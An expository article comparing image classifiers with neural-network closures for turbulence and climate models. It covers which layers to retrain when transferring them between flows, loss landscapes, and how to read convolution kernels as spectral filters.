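Classifiers and closures both summarise. Batterman and Woodward compare classification to the step from molecules to viscosity, in which a single number sums up the arrangement of countless particles. A closure does something similar when it replaces many unresolved eddies with their average effect, but it does so separately for each of 16,384 cells, and each output has a sign and a size.

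### Networks that keep every grid point

Many classifiers shrink the image as it passes through the network. A max-pooling layer divides its input into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. A block containing 0, 0, 0 and 9 becomes a 9, and so does a block containing four 9s, though their sums are 9 and 36. Pooling therefore discards the position of the largest value and the other values in the block. Dense (fully connected) layers, like those at the end of AlexNet, then combine the remaining values into scores for the labels.

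The turbulence network has neither. All its layers keep the full 128 by 128 grid, and the last one is linear. Subel and colleagues chose this design because their earlier work and a few other studies had found it more accurate for closures.

The turbulence network has no dense layers, which matters for the retraining rule. In 2014, Yosinski and colleagues found that specialised features were the main cause of the loss only in layers 6 and 7, which are both dense, so the clearest evidence for specialised deep features comes from dense layers. Dense layers can't be the whole explanation, though, because the 18-layer and 34-layer ResNets that Babaiee and colleagues tested have only one, at the very end, and still lost almost as much accuracy as the 2014 network.

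Structure also limits which tools can be used. The Fourier analysis in the 2023 study works well because the simulated flow repeats at its borders and the network's layers mostly slide kernels over their input. The researchers expect that networks with pooling or dense layers would need a modified version. Flows that vary from place to place, such as ocean currents, might need one too, and for these the researchers suggest replacing Fourier's endless waves with wavelets, which are short and localised.

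But designers choose a network's structure, and the structural difference has shrunk. Walrus, a 2025 model trained to predict many kinds of fluid-like systems, uses a vision transformer, a design that came from image research. Image networks that label every pixel also have to return a full map. Researchers can now study nearly the same architecture on photographs and on physics data, which makes it easier to tell the effects of the data from those of the design.

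### What an explanation is for

A fourth difference is in the purpose of the explanation, not in the network. People usually explain an image classifier to check it. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, give the example of a network that classifies a picture as a dog because of two pointy ears and fur. This explanation satisfies the user, who already knows what dogs look like. A scientist also wants to learn why nature behaves as it does, so an explanation has to connect with established principles.

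Rowan and Doostan mainly criticise the habit of treating short formulas as interpretable in a neighbouring field, where researchers search data for short equations. All 16 papers they reviewed from that field did this. Half also required that a reader could see how the formula behaves across a range of inputs, and only two addressed what its terms mean physically.

Their counterexample is a fit to the bending of a beam, *u* = λ₁*F* − λ₂*F*², where *F* is the force on the end of the beam and *u* is how far the end moves. An engineer recognises ordinary elastic bending in the first term and stiffening at large bends in the second. If *F* were instead hours of study and *u* a test score, the formula would be just as short, but nobody could say what its terms stand for. Similarly, Kepler's laws of planetary motion were compact in 1619, but nobody could say why they held until Newton derived them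 from gravity some 70 years later.

Rowan and Doostan therefore call a learned model interpretable if it follows from basic physical principles or fills an empirical slot in a model that does. Taken literally, this definition makes the turbulence network interpretable even if nobody has examined any of its 930,000 weights, because the network supplies the missing term Π, which appears when one averages the equations of fluid flow. Rowan and Doostan accept a parallel case, a formula for the energy stored in a stretched material, which they say would stay interpretable even as a large neural network. Their definition addresses what a model stands for, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what the layers do.

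Gambhir and colleagues use "interpretable" in almost the opposite way, to mean that we have insight into a model's structure, whether or not anyone can link it to physics. They call the standard formulas for how matter is spread through dark matter halos, the clumps of invisible matter around galaxies, interpretable because cosmologists know what each parameter does, even though nobody can fully explain why halos have that shape. By this definition, Kepler's laws would have been interpretable before Newton, whereas Rowan and Doostan call them uninterpretable. The disagreement is about more than terminology, because Gambhir and colleagues hold that some understanding of a model's structure or behaviour must come before any explanation, so a completely opaque closure would not satisfy them. Their approach is more useful here because Hassanzadeh's complaint was about understanding the network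 and then connecting it to the physics.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, explain why it is hard to connect a network's parts to what it models. They first predict Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades with a linear formula, which starts at 10.46 for a pupil with an average grade in Portuguese and adds 0.77 for each point above it. Both numbers describe pupils' grades. A three-layer network that uses all the available information cuts the mean squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to anything about pupils. They conclude that scientists should analyse the model as a whole, and should not confuse auditing a model with learning about the world. They also point out that most work on concepts inside networks uses images, where people can arguably recognise nested concepts more easily.

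When a network contains something that nobody recognises, what to do next depends on the purpose of the explanation. In a classifier, the unfamiliar element is most likely a quirk. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a physicist of Newton's time whose fitting program adds a small term in 1/*r*³ to the usual gravitational energy. The physicist could blame the fitting method, distrust the model, or suspect that Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity later supplied a term of that form. Under Rowan and Doostan's definition, such a term would be uninterpretable until someone derived it, and they accept that new principles will always fail their test at first.

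### Scientific networks are not one class

Turbulence closures differ from photo classifiers in all four ways at once, but many scientific networks differ in only one or two.

Networks that read medical scans are often ordinary classifiers that return a diagnosis. The brain-scan study that Subel and colleagues cite for the received rule used one. These networks differ from photograph classifiers only in their inputs, and sometimes only slightly. Mammograms typically have steeper spectra than photographs, so they have relatively less fine detail.

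Galaxy images are photographs of bright objects on a nearly black background, much like the night sky that Field expected to break his rule. They also have no natural top or bottom, so some designers build networks whose output doesn't change when the image is rotated or mirrored. The output may be a label for the galaxy's shape or a number such as its redshift, which measures how much its light has been stretched and helps estimate its distance.

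DNA sequences differ from photographs more than fluid flows do. They are strings of four letters with no intermediate values, so they have no counterpart to smooth regions and gradual edges. Distant positions in a biological sequence may also interact. The designers of AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, designed it to use the fact that parts of a protein that touch in the folded shape tend to have linked mutation histories. An explanation of its predictions therefore draws on evolution, which the study of photographs would not have suggested.

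Weather fields are the most similar to the turbulence maps, since both have several physical quantities linked by equations and a number to predict at every point. But the atmosphere lies on a rotating sphere with mountains and coasts, so a storm would behave differently if it were moved from the tropics to the pole. In the simulated square, a vortex usually behaves much the same wherever it is.

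The table matches each difference with the lesson from image classifiers that it threatens most.

| Difference | Lesson at risk | Reason | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The spectrum changes between datasets | Retrain the deep layers | The rule assumes that simple, shared properties stay the same | Flows and weather |
| Inputs lack objects with sharp borders | Layers near the input learn edge and stripe detectors | These filters suit the statistics of photographs | DNA above all, flows less clearly |
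| The output is a field, with no label | Heat maps point at the labelled object | There are thousands of outputs to explain and no named object | Closures and weather, but few scans |
| The network has no pooling or dense layers | Retrain the deep layers | Deep layers don't have to condense the input into a label | The turbulence closures, but not models like Walrus |
| Explanations have to reach physics | Features match familiar concepts | A recognisable feature may play no part in the theory, and an unfamiliar one may be new science | All fields, but less so where a network only replaces a human reader of scans |

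Scans and galaxy images help separate the effect of inputs from the effects of targets and structure, because they differ from ordinary photographs but often still have class labels. If a lesson fails on them in a standard classifier, the failure cannot come from a target that is a field or from missing pooling layers.

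## Which layers did turbulence networks need retrained?

Before Subel and colleagues (2023) found that the image rule failed, the same group had followed it successfully. In *Stable a posteriori LES of 2D turbulence using convolutional neural networks*, Guan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2021) moved a closure to more turbulent flows by retraining its last layers. Retraining deep layers can therefore work in turbulence. But the 2023 study, the first in turbulence or weather research to compare the layers directly, found that retraining a shallow layer works better, though how much better varies a lot from case to case.

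### Earlier successes with deep layers

Guan and colleagues studied decaying turbulence, in which a fluid starts out swirling at random and friction gradually slows it down, with nothing stirring it again. The important setting is the Reynolds number, which measures how far the fluid's momentum outweighs its viscosity. Flows with higher Reynolds numbers have finer eddies, so simulating them to produce training data takes more computation. It would therefore be useful to train a closure at a low Reynolds number and adapt it to a higher one with very little new data.

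Their network has the same design as the one in the 2023 study, but works on a grid of 256 by 256 cells. They call it a ten-layer network, but it has 927,041 parameters, exactly as many as the eleven-layer network in the 2023 study. Versions with five or eight layers fitted the training data less well. In the journal version, Guan, Chattopadhyay and Subel (2022) add that networks with more layers overfit.

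Researchers trained a turbulence network on 50,000 snapshots of a flow at Reynolds number 8,000. When they used it on flows at 32,000 and 64,000, the simulations had the wrong amount of energy at the smallest scales the coarse grid can resolve. They froze the first eight layers and retrained the last two on 500 snapshots from the new flow. The simulations became as accurate as those using a network trained on 50,000 snapshots of the new flow. Retraining the last four layers worked about equally well.

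Comparing this with networks that Guan and colleagues trained from scratch at a Reynolds number of 32,000 shows how much the old network contributes. The correlation is between the predicted and true maps of Π, the missing term.

| Training snapshots | Offline correlation | Simulation with the closure |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.78 | Blows up |
| 1,000 | 0.83 | Blows up |
| 10,000 | 0.90 | Noisy and unphysical from some starting states |
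| 30,000 | 0.92 | Stable and accurate |
| 50,000 | 0.93 | Stable and accurate |

With 500 snapshots, a new network makes the simulation blow up, while an old network with two retrained layers runs well. The table also shows that a small difference in offline accuracy can separate a bad closure from a good one. Guan and colleagues warn that the correlation threshold, between 0.90 and 0.92, may be different for other flows. It certainly doesn't apply to other kinds of closure. A standard physics-based closure in the same study has a correlation of only 0.55 and never blows up, because it can only drain energy from the flow.

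They suspect that the instability comes from backscatter, the transfer of energy from the unresolved eddies back to the resolved ones. The network trained on 500 snapshots had a correlation of 0.63 at the grid points with backscatter and 0.78 at the points where energy moves the other way. With 50,000 snapshots, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.96.

Guan and colleagues did not try retraining the shallow layers, so their success shows that retraining deep layers was good enough, not that it was the best choice. Their most impressive result, a 16-fold increase in the Reynolds number to 128,000, is not a clean test of retraining deep layers because they also trained a new shallow one. That flow needed a finer grid of 512 by 512 cells, so they added a first layer with random weights, followed by a step that halves the grid, and trained this first layer together with the last two. Subel and colleagues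 later cited this result as a success for retraining deep layers, but the new first layer may have contributed.

The group had also retrained deep layers successfully on Burgers' equation, a one-dimensional stand-in for turbulence. In *Stable and Generalizable Subgrid Modeling of Forced Burgers Turbulence Using Neural Networks*, Subel, Chattopadhyay and colleagues found that a fivefold rise in the Reynolds number made their network worse, and that retraining its final layers fixed the problem. According to Guan and colleagues, the group's experiments with this equation suggested that accuracy depended mainly on the number of retraining snapshots, as long as more than one layer was retrained. So by 2021 there was some reason to think that the choice of layers didn't matter much.

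### Six flows and 129 combinations

In the 2023 study, Subel and colleagues retrained only the nine hidden layers, those between the first and the last. Each has 102,464 parameters (25 weights in each of 4,096 kernels, plus 64 biases), or about 11% of the network. Retraining layer 2 therefore adjusts the same number of parameters as retraining layer 10, so any difference in the results must come from the layer's position or from what it had already learned.

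The researchers simulated six flows and paired them into three cases, each with a base and a target. In Case 1, the base is decaying turbulence and the target is forced turbulence, which a fixed pattern of stirring keeps going. In Case 2, the Reynolds number rises a hundredfold from base to target, which the researchers believed was the largest such jump anyone had attempted with transfer learning. In Case 3, only the stirring changes, from a fine pattern to a coarse one.

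Subel and colleagues trained each base network on 2,000 snapshots, which they consider a large training set because the snapshots were about 1,000 time steps apart and so span two million steps of the computationally demanding simulation. The earlier study by Guan and colleagues used 50,000 snapshots, but took one every 10 steps, so neighbouring snapshots were nearly the same.

For each case they retrained every combination of one, two or three of the nine hidden layers (9 + 36 + 84 = 129 combinations), keeping the other layers fixed. Each time they trained until the error stopped falling, which took about 50 passes through the data.

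The offline score was again the correlation with the true maps of Π, averaged over 100 unseen snapshots. The online test compared the energy at each wavenumber with that in the fine simulation, using five runs that each covered as much time as a million steps of the fine simulation. The table gives the results, where Re is the Reynolds number.

| Case | Base flow | Target flow | Best layers to retrain | Worst single layer | Simulation after retraining the worst layer |
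|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decaying, Re 32,000 | Forced at wavenumber 4, Re 10,000 | 2 and 5 | 10 | As poor as with no retraining |
| 2 | Forced at wavenumber 4, Re 1,000 | Forced at wavenumber 4, Re 100,000 | 2 | 7 | Noticeably worse than with layer 2 |
| 3 | Forced at wavenumber 25, Re 20,000 | Forced at wavenumber 4, Re 20,000 | 2 | 10 | Only slightly worse than with layer 2 |

### Layer 2 came first, by very different margins

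Case 1 is the clearest failure of the rule from image classifiers. Offline correlation fell substantially as the retrained layer moved deeper, and retraining layer 10 did not improve the online results. Retraining layer 2 alone removed most of the error, leaving a small amount at wavenumbers above 40, and retraining layer 5 as well removed the rest.

In Case 3, the offline correlation also fell as the retrained layer got deeper. Online, however, retraining even layer 10 brought the simulation's energy close to the truth, and retraining layer 2 was only slightly better. Someone who followed the image rule would have got a good climate-style simulation and had no reason to suspect that retraining a different layer would work better.

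In case 2, results didn't get steadily worse as the retrained layer got deeper. Retraining layer 2 was still best in both tests, but retraining layer 7, in the middle of the network, was worse than retraining any other layer, including the deeper layers 8, 9 and 10. "Shallower is better" is therefore too strong a summary of the three cases, even though layer 2 was best in all of them.

The researchers attribute this to scale. They found that retraining a deep layer has little effect on the large-scale part of the network's output because of that layer's kernels, while retraining layer 2 can change all scales. In Case 2 the flows differ mostly at small scales, which the deep layers can also learn, so the depth of the retrained layer matters less.

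Case 3 doesn't fit this explanation well. The true map of Π gains large-scale structure in this case and hardly changes at small scales, so retraining layer 10 should have failed worse here than anywhere else. It did come last offline, but it did well online. This may be because the base network's simulation went wrong mainly at wavenumbers above 10, and retraining layer 10 did change the network's activations in that range. If so, the remaining large-scale errors in Π did little harm to the energy spectrum. Subel and colleagues don't discuss the mismatch, which is a reason for caution about their account of why retraining layer 2 works best.

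The results also bear on the overfitting argument for the image rule. Two hundred labelled photographs give a classifier 200 labels to match, while the 200 retraining snapshots gave the closure 200 maps of 16,384 values each. That is about 3.3 million values, or some 32 for every weight and bias in layer 2. Neighbouring values on a map are similar, so they contain less information than 3.3 million independent values would. Still, a closure gets far more information from each example than a classifier does, which may partly explain why so little data was enough to retrain a whole hidden layer.

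### Choosing the layer in advance

Subel and colleagues used the loss landscape as a first test that takes little compute, so they could avoid such a search for every new flow.

1. Take the base network and feed it inputs from the target flow.
2. Choose the layer or layers to test, and write θ* for all their weights and biases. Keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Pick two random directions, *v*₁ and *v*₂, in which to change θ*, and scale them by the overall size of θ*.
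4. Move θ* by different amounts along both directions and compute the error each time.

In symbols, they compute

$$L(\delta_1,\delta_2) = L\Big(C\big(u_{\text{target}},\,[\theta_{\text{fixed}},\ \theta^{*}+\delta_1 v_1+\delta_2 v_2]\big)\Big)$$

where *L* is the error, *C* the network, *u* its input, and δ₁ and δ₂ run from −2 to 2. Plotting *L* over the two amounts gives a surface.

Suppose a layer has just two weights, 3 and 4, which form a vector of length 5. A random direction of the same length could be (−4, 3). Adding δ times this direction to the weights gives −1 and 7 when δ = 1, and −5 and 10 when δ = 2. One computes the network's error at these settings and many in between. An error surface shaped like a smooth, shallow bowl suggests that training will easily reach a good solution, while a rugged surface or enormous errors suggest that training will be difficult.

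In all three cases, the error surface for the best layers to retrain (2 and 5 together in Case 1, layer 2 in the others) was smooth and much lower than the surface for the deepest layers. The researchers also computed surfaces along the two directions in which the error curves upward most steeply, a less arbitrary choice than random directions. When they retrained layers 2, 6 and 10 separately, the error fell fastest for layer 2 in every case, as expected from the surfaces.

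They combine the test with their spectral analysis into a procedure for any new base and target system:

1. Compare the spectra of the inputs and outputs in the two systems to find the scales at which they differ.
2. Compute loss landscapes for various combinations of layers, and prefer the combinations with smooth, low surfaces. It also helps to check whether the base network's kernels are recognisable filters.
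3. Retrain the chosen layers, then check the spectra of the activations to see whether the network has learned the differences found in step 1.
4. Look at the kernels that changed most, and check that they act on the scales that needed to change.

Steps 1 and 2 guide the choice and need no retraining. Steps 3 and 4 explain the result afterwards and catch mistakes. Subel and colleagues consider step 1 necessary even for turbulence, although the smallest scales of turbulent flows behave much alike everywhere and the large ones depend on the stirring and the surroundings. They don't assume that retraining must always learn large scales, because Π also changed at small scales in Cases 1 and 2. They add that two datasets can differ at any scale when, for example, one comes from simulations and the other from observations.

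The procedure is sensible, but the study doesn't show that it can pick a layer. Subel and colleagues computed the landscapes for cases where they had already found the best layers by trying the combinations. They did not use the landscape to choose a layer for a fourth pair of flows and then check that choice against a full search. They also made the comparison easy by setting the best layers against the deepest. In Case 2 the worst layer was layer 7, so a landscape for the deepest layers can't show whether the test would have identified it as a poor choice. In Case 3 the landscape for the deep layers looked unfavourable, yet retraining layer 10 gave a good simulation.

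A more basic worry is that the landscapes are drawn along random directions, while retraining moves the weights in the direction that reduces the error. In these networks, retraining changed a few kernels a lot and the rest very little, and a random direction among 102,464 parameters will almost never line up with that path. A landscape is useful for showing how rough the surroundings are, but a layer with rough surroundings could still have a good solution nearby. Step 1 doesn't settle the choice either, because, as the researchers say, no complete theory links a layer's depth to the scales it can learn.

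### How far the result reaches

Given the evidence, Subel and colleagues are right to be cautious about applying their findings beyond this one setting, and a few features of the experiment limit the result further.

All six flows are two-dimensional, obey the same equation and fill the same square domain with periodic boundaries. The targets are also all stirred at wavenumber 4 with the same drag, except in an offline check that runs Case 3 in reverse. The three cases start from different flows but have similar targets, so the repeated success of retraining layer 2 is less surprising than it would be if the cases were independent.

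The search had limits too. It covered only hidden layers, which left out the first and output layers. It retrained at most three layers at a time, so it didn't test retraining the whole network, which gave the best results in the 2014 photograph experiment. The error bars show how much the results vary between test snapshots and between stretches of simulation, but not how much they would vary after training the base network again from different random weights. The gap between layers 2 and 10 in Case 1 is so large that a second training run would probably not reverse it, but a second run could change the ranking in Case 3, where the results nearly tied.

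The study also contains no image classifier, so its contrast with photographs rests on the literature. The explanation for this contrast changed slightly between the preprint and the journal version. In the preprint, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022) traced the usual wisdom to studies of static images, which they said often lack a continuous spectrum of scales. The journal version refers to the classification of static images and to a "broad" continuous spectrum. It thus gives both the images and the task as possible reasons, but the experiment varies neither.

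The experiment does vary the difference between base and target, which the group was already stressing in 2021. In *Data-Driven Subgrid-Scale Modeling*, a talk that year on the same three cases, Hassanzadeh, Guan and colleagues said that the shallowest layers were best to retrain because the old and new data differed mainly at large scales. For other applications, they expected the best layers to depend on how the data differ, and possibly on the network's design. In later work by the group, Darman and colleagues corrected a nine-layer closure for a simulated ocean by retraining a single layer, which fits the idea that a small, well-chosen change is enough.

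This conditional version of the claim is better supported than the one in the press release, and it also explains the earlier successes. When Guan and colleagues raised the Reynolds number, the errors appeared at the finest scales of the grid, where deep layers can still learn. On this view, their closure did well with its last layers retrained because of the kind of change it had to adapt to, and a network doesn't necessarily break the rule from image classifiers just because it models turbulence.

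## What filters do networks learn from images and from flows?

Subel and colleagues attribute the success of retraining layer 2 to its kernels, which can change how the network handles the large scales of a flow. This explanation depends on reading kernels as filters, which is mathematically sound. But almost any small grid of weights looks like some kind of filter, so labeling a kernel "low-pass" doesn't by itself show that the network has learned physics.

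### From a grid of weights to a filter

A 5 by 5 kernel is much smaller than the 128 by 128 map it slides over. In their 2022 preprint, Subel and colleagues surround the kernel with zeros until it is as large as the map and then take its Fourier transform. The zeros add no information. They only make it possible to calculate how the kernel treats every ripple that the map can contain. By the convolution theorem,

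$$W \circledast g = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\big(\hat{\tilde W} \odot \hat g\big)$$

where $\tilde W$ is the padded kernel, a hat marks a Fourier transform, ⊙ multiplies two grids entry by entry, and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the result back into a map. The entry of $\hat{\tilde W}$ at each wavenumber is the kernel's gain there, the factor by which it multiplies that ripple.

On a row of 128 points, a filter that averages five neighbouring points multiplies a wave with *k* cycles along the row by (1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ)/5, where θ = 2π*k*/128. This factor, the gain, falls from 0.96 at wavenumber *k* = 4 to 0.27 at *k* = 20. The kernel (−1, 2, −1) has the gain 2 − 2cos θ, which rises from 0.04 to 0.89 between the same wavenumbers.

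| Kernel | Wavenumber 0 (uniform part) | Wavenumber 4 | Wavenumber 20 | Wavenumber 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five neighbours | 1 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.2 |
| (−1, 2, −1) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.89 | 4 |

The last column is easy to check by hand. The finest ripple has the values 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, which average to 0.2, and the other kernel gives 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 at each crest.

The example also shows that such small filters separate nearby scales poorly. The five-point average passes 0.998 of wavenumber 1 and 0.96 of wavenumber 4, so a ripple that spans the whole row and one that repeats four times come through almost equally. Only kernels with large weights of opposite sign, or many layers in succession, can separate scales this close.

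On a two-dimensional map, each ripple has a horizontal and a vertical wavenumber, so a kernel's spectrum can be drawn as an image. A low-pass filter's spectrum is bright in the middle, a high-pass filter's in the corners, and a band-pass filter's in between. A Gabor filter's spectrum has two bright spots on opposite sides of the centre, and their position gives the width and direction of the stripes the filter responds to.

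Summing the filtered channels and adding the bias, which affects only wavenumber 0, gives what the preprint calls the linear activation *h*. Applying σ then amounts to multiplying the map by 1 where *h* is positive and by 0 elsewhere. A multiplication on the map is a convolution in the spectrum, so

$$\hat g_\ell^{\,j} = \Big(\sum_{\alpha} e^{-i(k_x x_\alpha + k_y y_\alpha)}\Big) \circledast \hat h_\ell^{\,j}$$

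where the sum runs over the grid points α at which *h* is positive. Unlike a kernel, σ can create ripples that were not there before. A pure ripple of wavenumber 4 and strength 1 comes out as a uniform part of 0.32, a ripple of wavenumber 4 with strength 0.5, one of wavenumber 8 with strength 0.21, and fainter ones beyond. If fine ripples are strong in one half of a map and absent from the other, σ even produces a large-scale contrast between the halves. A kernel's own spectrum is therefore an incomplete guide to what its layer does.

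Subel and colleagues compared the spectra of the activations before and after the nonlinearity σ. In all three cases, the new weights changed the spectra substantially through the linear part alone. The nonlinearity had a significant effect only in Case 1, the move from decaying to stirred turbulence.

### Which kernels changed in the turbulence network

Each hidden layer has 4,096 kernels, too many to inspect usefully one by one. Subel and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group kernels with similar spectra, then looked at the average spectrum of each group. They recognised low-pass, high-pass, band-pass and Gabor filters in layers 2 and 10 of all three base networks.

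The preprint lists only low-, band- and high-pass filters. The journal version adds Gabor filters and refers to similar findings in vision. Someone has to look at the group averages and name them, so the list depends partly on that person's judgment.

The results of retraining are less open to interpretation. Subel and colleagues measured how much each kernel's transform had changed, using the square root of the summed squared differences. A few kernels changed a lot and the rest hardly at all. This matches what theorists call lazy training, in which a network with far more weights than it needs can fit new data through small adjustments. The changes are also easier to interpret, because one can examine a handful of kernels instead of thousands.

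The researchers plotted the four layer 2 kernels that changed most in each of the three cases. Retraining had turned 11 of these 12 kernels from nearly inactive into clear low-pass filters. The exception, in Case 1, was a more complicated filter that affected where the activations were positive, and so acted partly through σ. One new low-pass kernel changed an activation's spectrum up to about wavenumber 20 but not at finer scales, as expected from the kernel's own spectrum.

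Retraining layer 10 turned inactive or complicated kernels into other complicated ones, often less coherent, though some were recognisable as band-pass or high-pass filters. One new high-pass kernel changed the activation only at high wavenumbers.

Retraining layer 2 changed the spectrum of the last hidden layer's activations (averaged over its 64 channels) at most wavenumbers, including the lowest. Retraining layer 10 left the spectrum almost unchanged at all scales in Case 1 and below wavenumber 10 in Cases 2 and 3. The true map of Π differed between base and target at large scales in every case, so a network that can't adjust those scales keeps part of its error.

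### Why a late layer adds little at large scales

Subel and colleagues show that layer 10 did not acquire low-pass filters, but they don't fully explain why. Geometry is probably part of the reason. Each layer extends the reach by two cells, so the number of layers from the retrained one to the output determines how much of that layer's input can affect one output cell.

| Retrained layer | Cells of its input that affect one output cell | Ripple that fits about once into this width |
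|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41 by 41 | Wavenumber 3 |
| 5 | 29 by 29 | Wavenumber 4 |
| 7 | 21 by 21 | Wavenumber 6 |
| 10 | 9 by 9 | Wavenumber 14 |

A ripple of wavenumber 4 repeats every 32 cells. Through a window 9 cells wide, it looks like a gentle slope, so it is hard to tell from a ripple of wavenumber 2 or 3. The table fits quite well with Cases 2 and 3, where retraining layer 10 had little effect below wavenumber 10.

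But a narrow window doesn't block large scales. Two successive five-point averages still pass 0.93 of the signal at wavenumber 4, and larger weights would amplify it. Layer 10 could in principle strengthen or weaken all the large scales together, but it could not easily treat them differently from one another. The narrow window also doesn't explain Case 1, where retraining layer 10 changed almost nothing even at the small scales that fit inside the window.

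Layer 10 is also limited by its input, because layers 1 to 9 keep the weights that suited the old flow. If none of their 64 output channels carries the large-scale pattern that the new flow requires, two more small kernels cannot recover it from 9 by 9 cells. One could test this by fitting a direct map from the frozen activations of layer 9 to the large-scale part of the true Π. A good fit would suggest that the problem is the difficulty of training layer 10 rather than missing information in the earlier layers.

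Subel and colleagues also point to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn large scales before small ones. Retraining layer 2 reduced the error fastest, so they suggest that layer 2 was learning the large scales while layer 10 was slowly learning the small ones. The kernels are consistent with this, but training speed is only indirect evidence, since a layer can train quickly for other reasons.

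### An ocean with eddies and jets

Darman and colleagues applied the same analysis to a simulated ocean with two layers of water. They used a quasi-geostrophic model, a simplification that works for large, strongly layered flows on a rotating planet. The ocean is a square 1,000 kilometres wide with periodic borders. The fine simulation uses 3.9-kilometre cells and resolves the eddies well. The coarse simulation uses 15.6-kilometre cells, which are too wide to resolve eddies with a characteristic scale of 20 kilometres, so it needs a closure.

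The researchers set up four cases. Cases 0 and 1 produce round eddies with no preferred direction, which are larger in Case 1. Cases 2 and 3 produce jets, long bands of current that run east and west. The closure is a network with nine convolutional layers that takes in the two velocity components of both water layers and returns the missing term for each water layer. They trained a base network on 40,000 samples from Case 0, then retrained only its second layer on a small amount of data from the other cases. They did not try retraining other layers, so their study doesn't show which layer is best to retrain.

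The table shows the results for the lower water layer, where the differences were clearest. The spectral error measures how far the predicted term's spectrum is from the true spectrum, relative to the error of a network trained on 40,000 samples of the target flow.

| Target | Correlation, base network | Correlation, layer 2 retrained on 2% of the data | Correlation, trained on the target | Spectral error, base network | Spectral error, layer 2 retrained |
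|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, larger eddies | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 13 times | 0.7 times |
| Case 2, jets | 0.634 | 0.891 | 0.923 | 6 times | 1.3 times |
| Case 3, jets | 0.835 | 0.931 | 0.960 | 9 times | 1.4 times |

In Case 1, the base network had the same correlation as the network trained on the target, but its spectral error was 13 times as large. Correlation does not depend on the overall strength of the features, so it can be high even when a network puts every feature in the right place but makes all of them too weak.

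When the base network received unfamiliar flows, its activation spectra were too low compared with those for its training flow, from the early layers through to the output. Retraining layer 2 raised the spectrum slightly in that layer, and the later layers passed the correction on until the output had about the right strength. The researchers saw this in all three target cases.

Over ten simulated years, the benefits were less consistent. Retraining improved the kinetic energy at fine scales in one case and at both the largest and finest scales in another, while in a third every closure did equally well. Darman and colleagues suspect that the solver's artificial damping of fine scales, which it needs for stability, hides part of the improvement.

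They then recorded the wavenumbers at which each of the 4,096 kernels in layer 2 responds most strongly. Most kernels were low-pass or high-pass filters. Gabor filters were less common and had no dominant direction, even after retraining on jets. Many kernels kept their peak at the same wavenumber and responded more strongly there, which fits the higher activation spectra. Among the kernels whose peak moved, many shifted towards larger scales, as in the turbulence network.

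Darman and colleagues conclude that networks learn the same kinds of filter whether or not the flow has a preferred direction, although one might have expected jets to produce stripe detectors aligned with them. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because the kernels they examined for the jets came from a network that had first trained on eddies. If retraining changes only a few kernels, as it did in the turbulence network, the rest are poor evidence of what networks learn from jets. Kernels from the networks trained on jets from the start would be a better test. Darman and colleagues also assign each kernel a single peak, although some have several, and they acknowledge that one number for scale can overlook direction.

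### Gravity waves and the problem of random kernels

Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2023) examined the kernels of a much smaller network in *Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations*. The network is part of a one-dimensional model of the tropical stratosphere, where the wind reverses direction in a cycle of about 28 months. Atmospheric gravity waves, ripples in the air that rise from below, drive this cycle. The network takes the wind at 37 heights and predicts the drag the waves exert at each height. Its 12 layers have kernels of five weights.

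On 37 points, a kernel can peak at any of 19 wavenumbers, from 0 to 18. About 65% of the kernels peaked at 0, 5, 13 or 18, and about 45% at 0 or 18. Pahlavan and colleagues connect this to the physics. A wave loses strength as it rises, so the drag at one height depends on the whole wind profile below, which a low-pass filter can summarise. The drag also depends on the local wind, because a wave slows down and breaks where the wind approaches the wave's speed. High-pass filters pick up such local detail.

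This account is plausible, but kernels with random weights would also often peak at the lowest or highest wavenumber. The gain there is a single sum of the weights, with equal signs at the lowest wavenumber and alternating signs at the highest. In between, the gain combines two sums, one for the cosine part of the ripple and one for the sine part, and is less often extreme. By a short calculation, kernels with three weights drawn from a bell curve peak at one of the two ends about 60% of the time. The share falls as kernels get wider, but with five weights it is still well above the 2 in 19 that an even spread would give.

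The 45% figure therefore needs to be compared with the figure for an untrained network before it can be credited to wave dynamics. The ocean kernels need the same comparison, because their peaks cluster in the middle and corners of the spectrum, where random 5 by 5 kernels are also unusually likely to peak. The filter names are even less informative, because every kernel peaks somewhere and is called low-pass, band-pass or high-pass depending on whether its peak is at low, middle or high wavenumbers.

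Changes in the same network after retraining are better evidence than counts, since chance affects the counts before and after alike. The low-pass filters that appeared in layer 2 of the turbulence networks are evidence of this kind, as is a comparison by Pahlavan and colleagues. They trained one network on 100 years of data and another on 18 months, which is shorter than one wind cycle. The second network's simulated winds became unrealistic, and its kernels peaked at the four favoured wavenumbers in different proportions from the first's. They then retrained two of the second network's layers using only long-term statistics of the wind. The cycle became realistic again, and the proportions moved closer to those of the first network.

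Pahlavan and colleagues suggest using these filter types as starting weights. When they tried to train a network on wind statistics from random starting weights, more than 95% of the simulations failed at each step. It is not yet known whether starting from these filters would work better. If it did, that would be stronger evidence for the filters than finding them in a trained network.

### Why image networks learn stripe detectors

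Vision researchers usually attribute Gabor filters to the training data. Photographs consist largely of contours at many scales, and a Gabor filter, which detects stripes, matches a piece of contour. In *Why Convolutional Networks Learn Oriented Bandpass Filters*, Hadji and Wildes (2020) instead attribute the filters to the design of the network.

Their argument starts from a property of convolution. Convolving a pure wave changes only its strength and position, so pure waves are called eigenfunctions of convolution. A kernel is too small to hold an endless wave, and the closest it can come is a wave that fades out towards the edges. On a map, this is an oriented band-pass filter, of which the Gabor filter is the standard example. The argument does not depend on the training data or the layer, so it predicts such filters in every convolutional layer of networks trained on any data.

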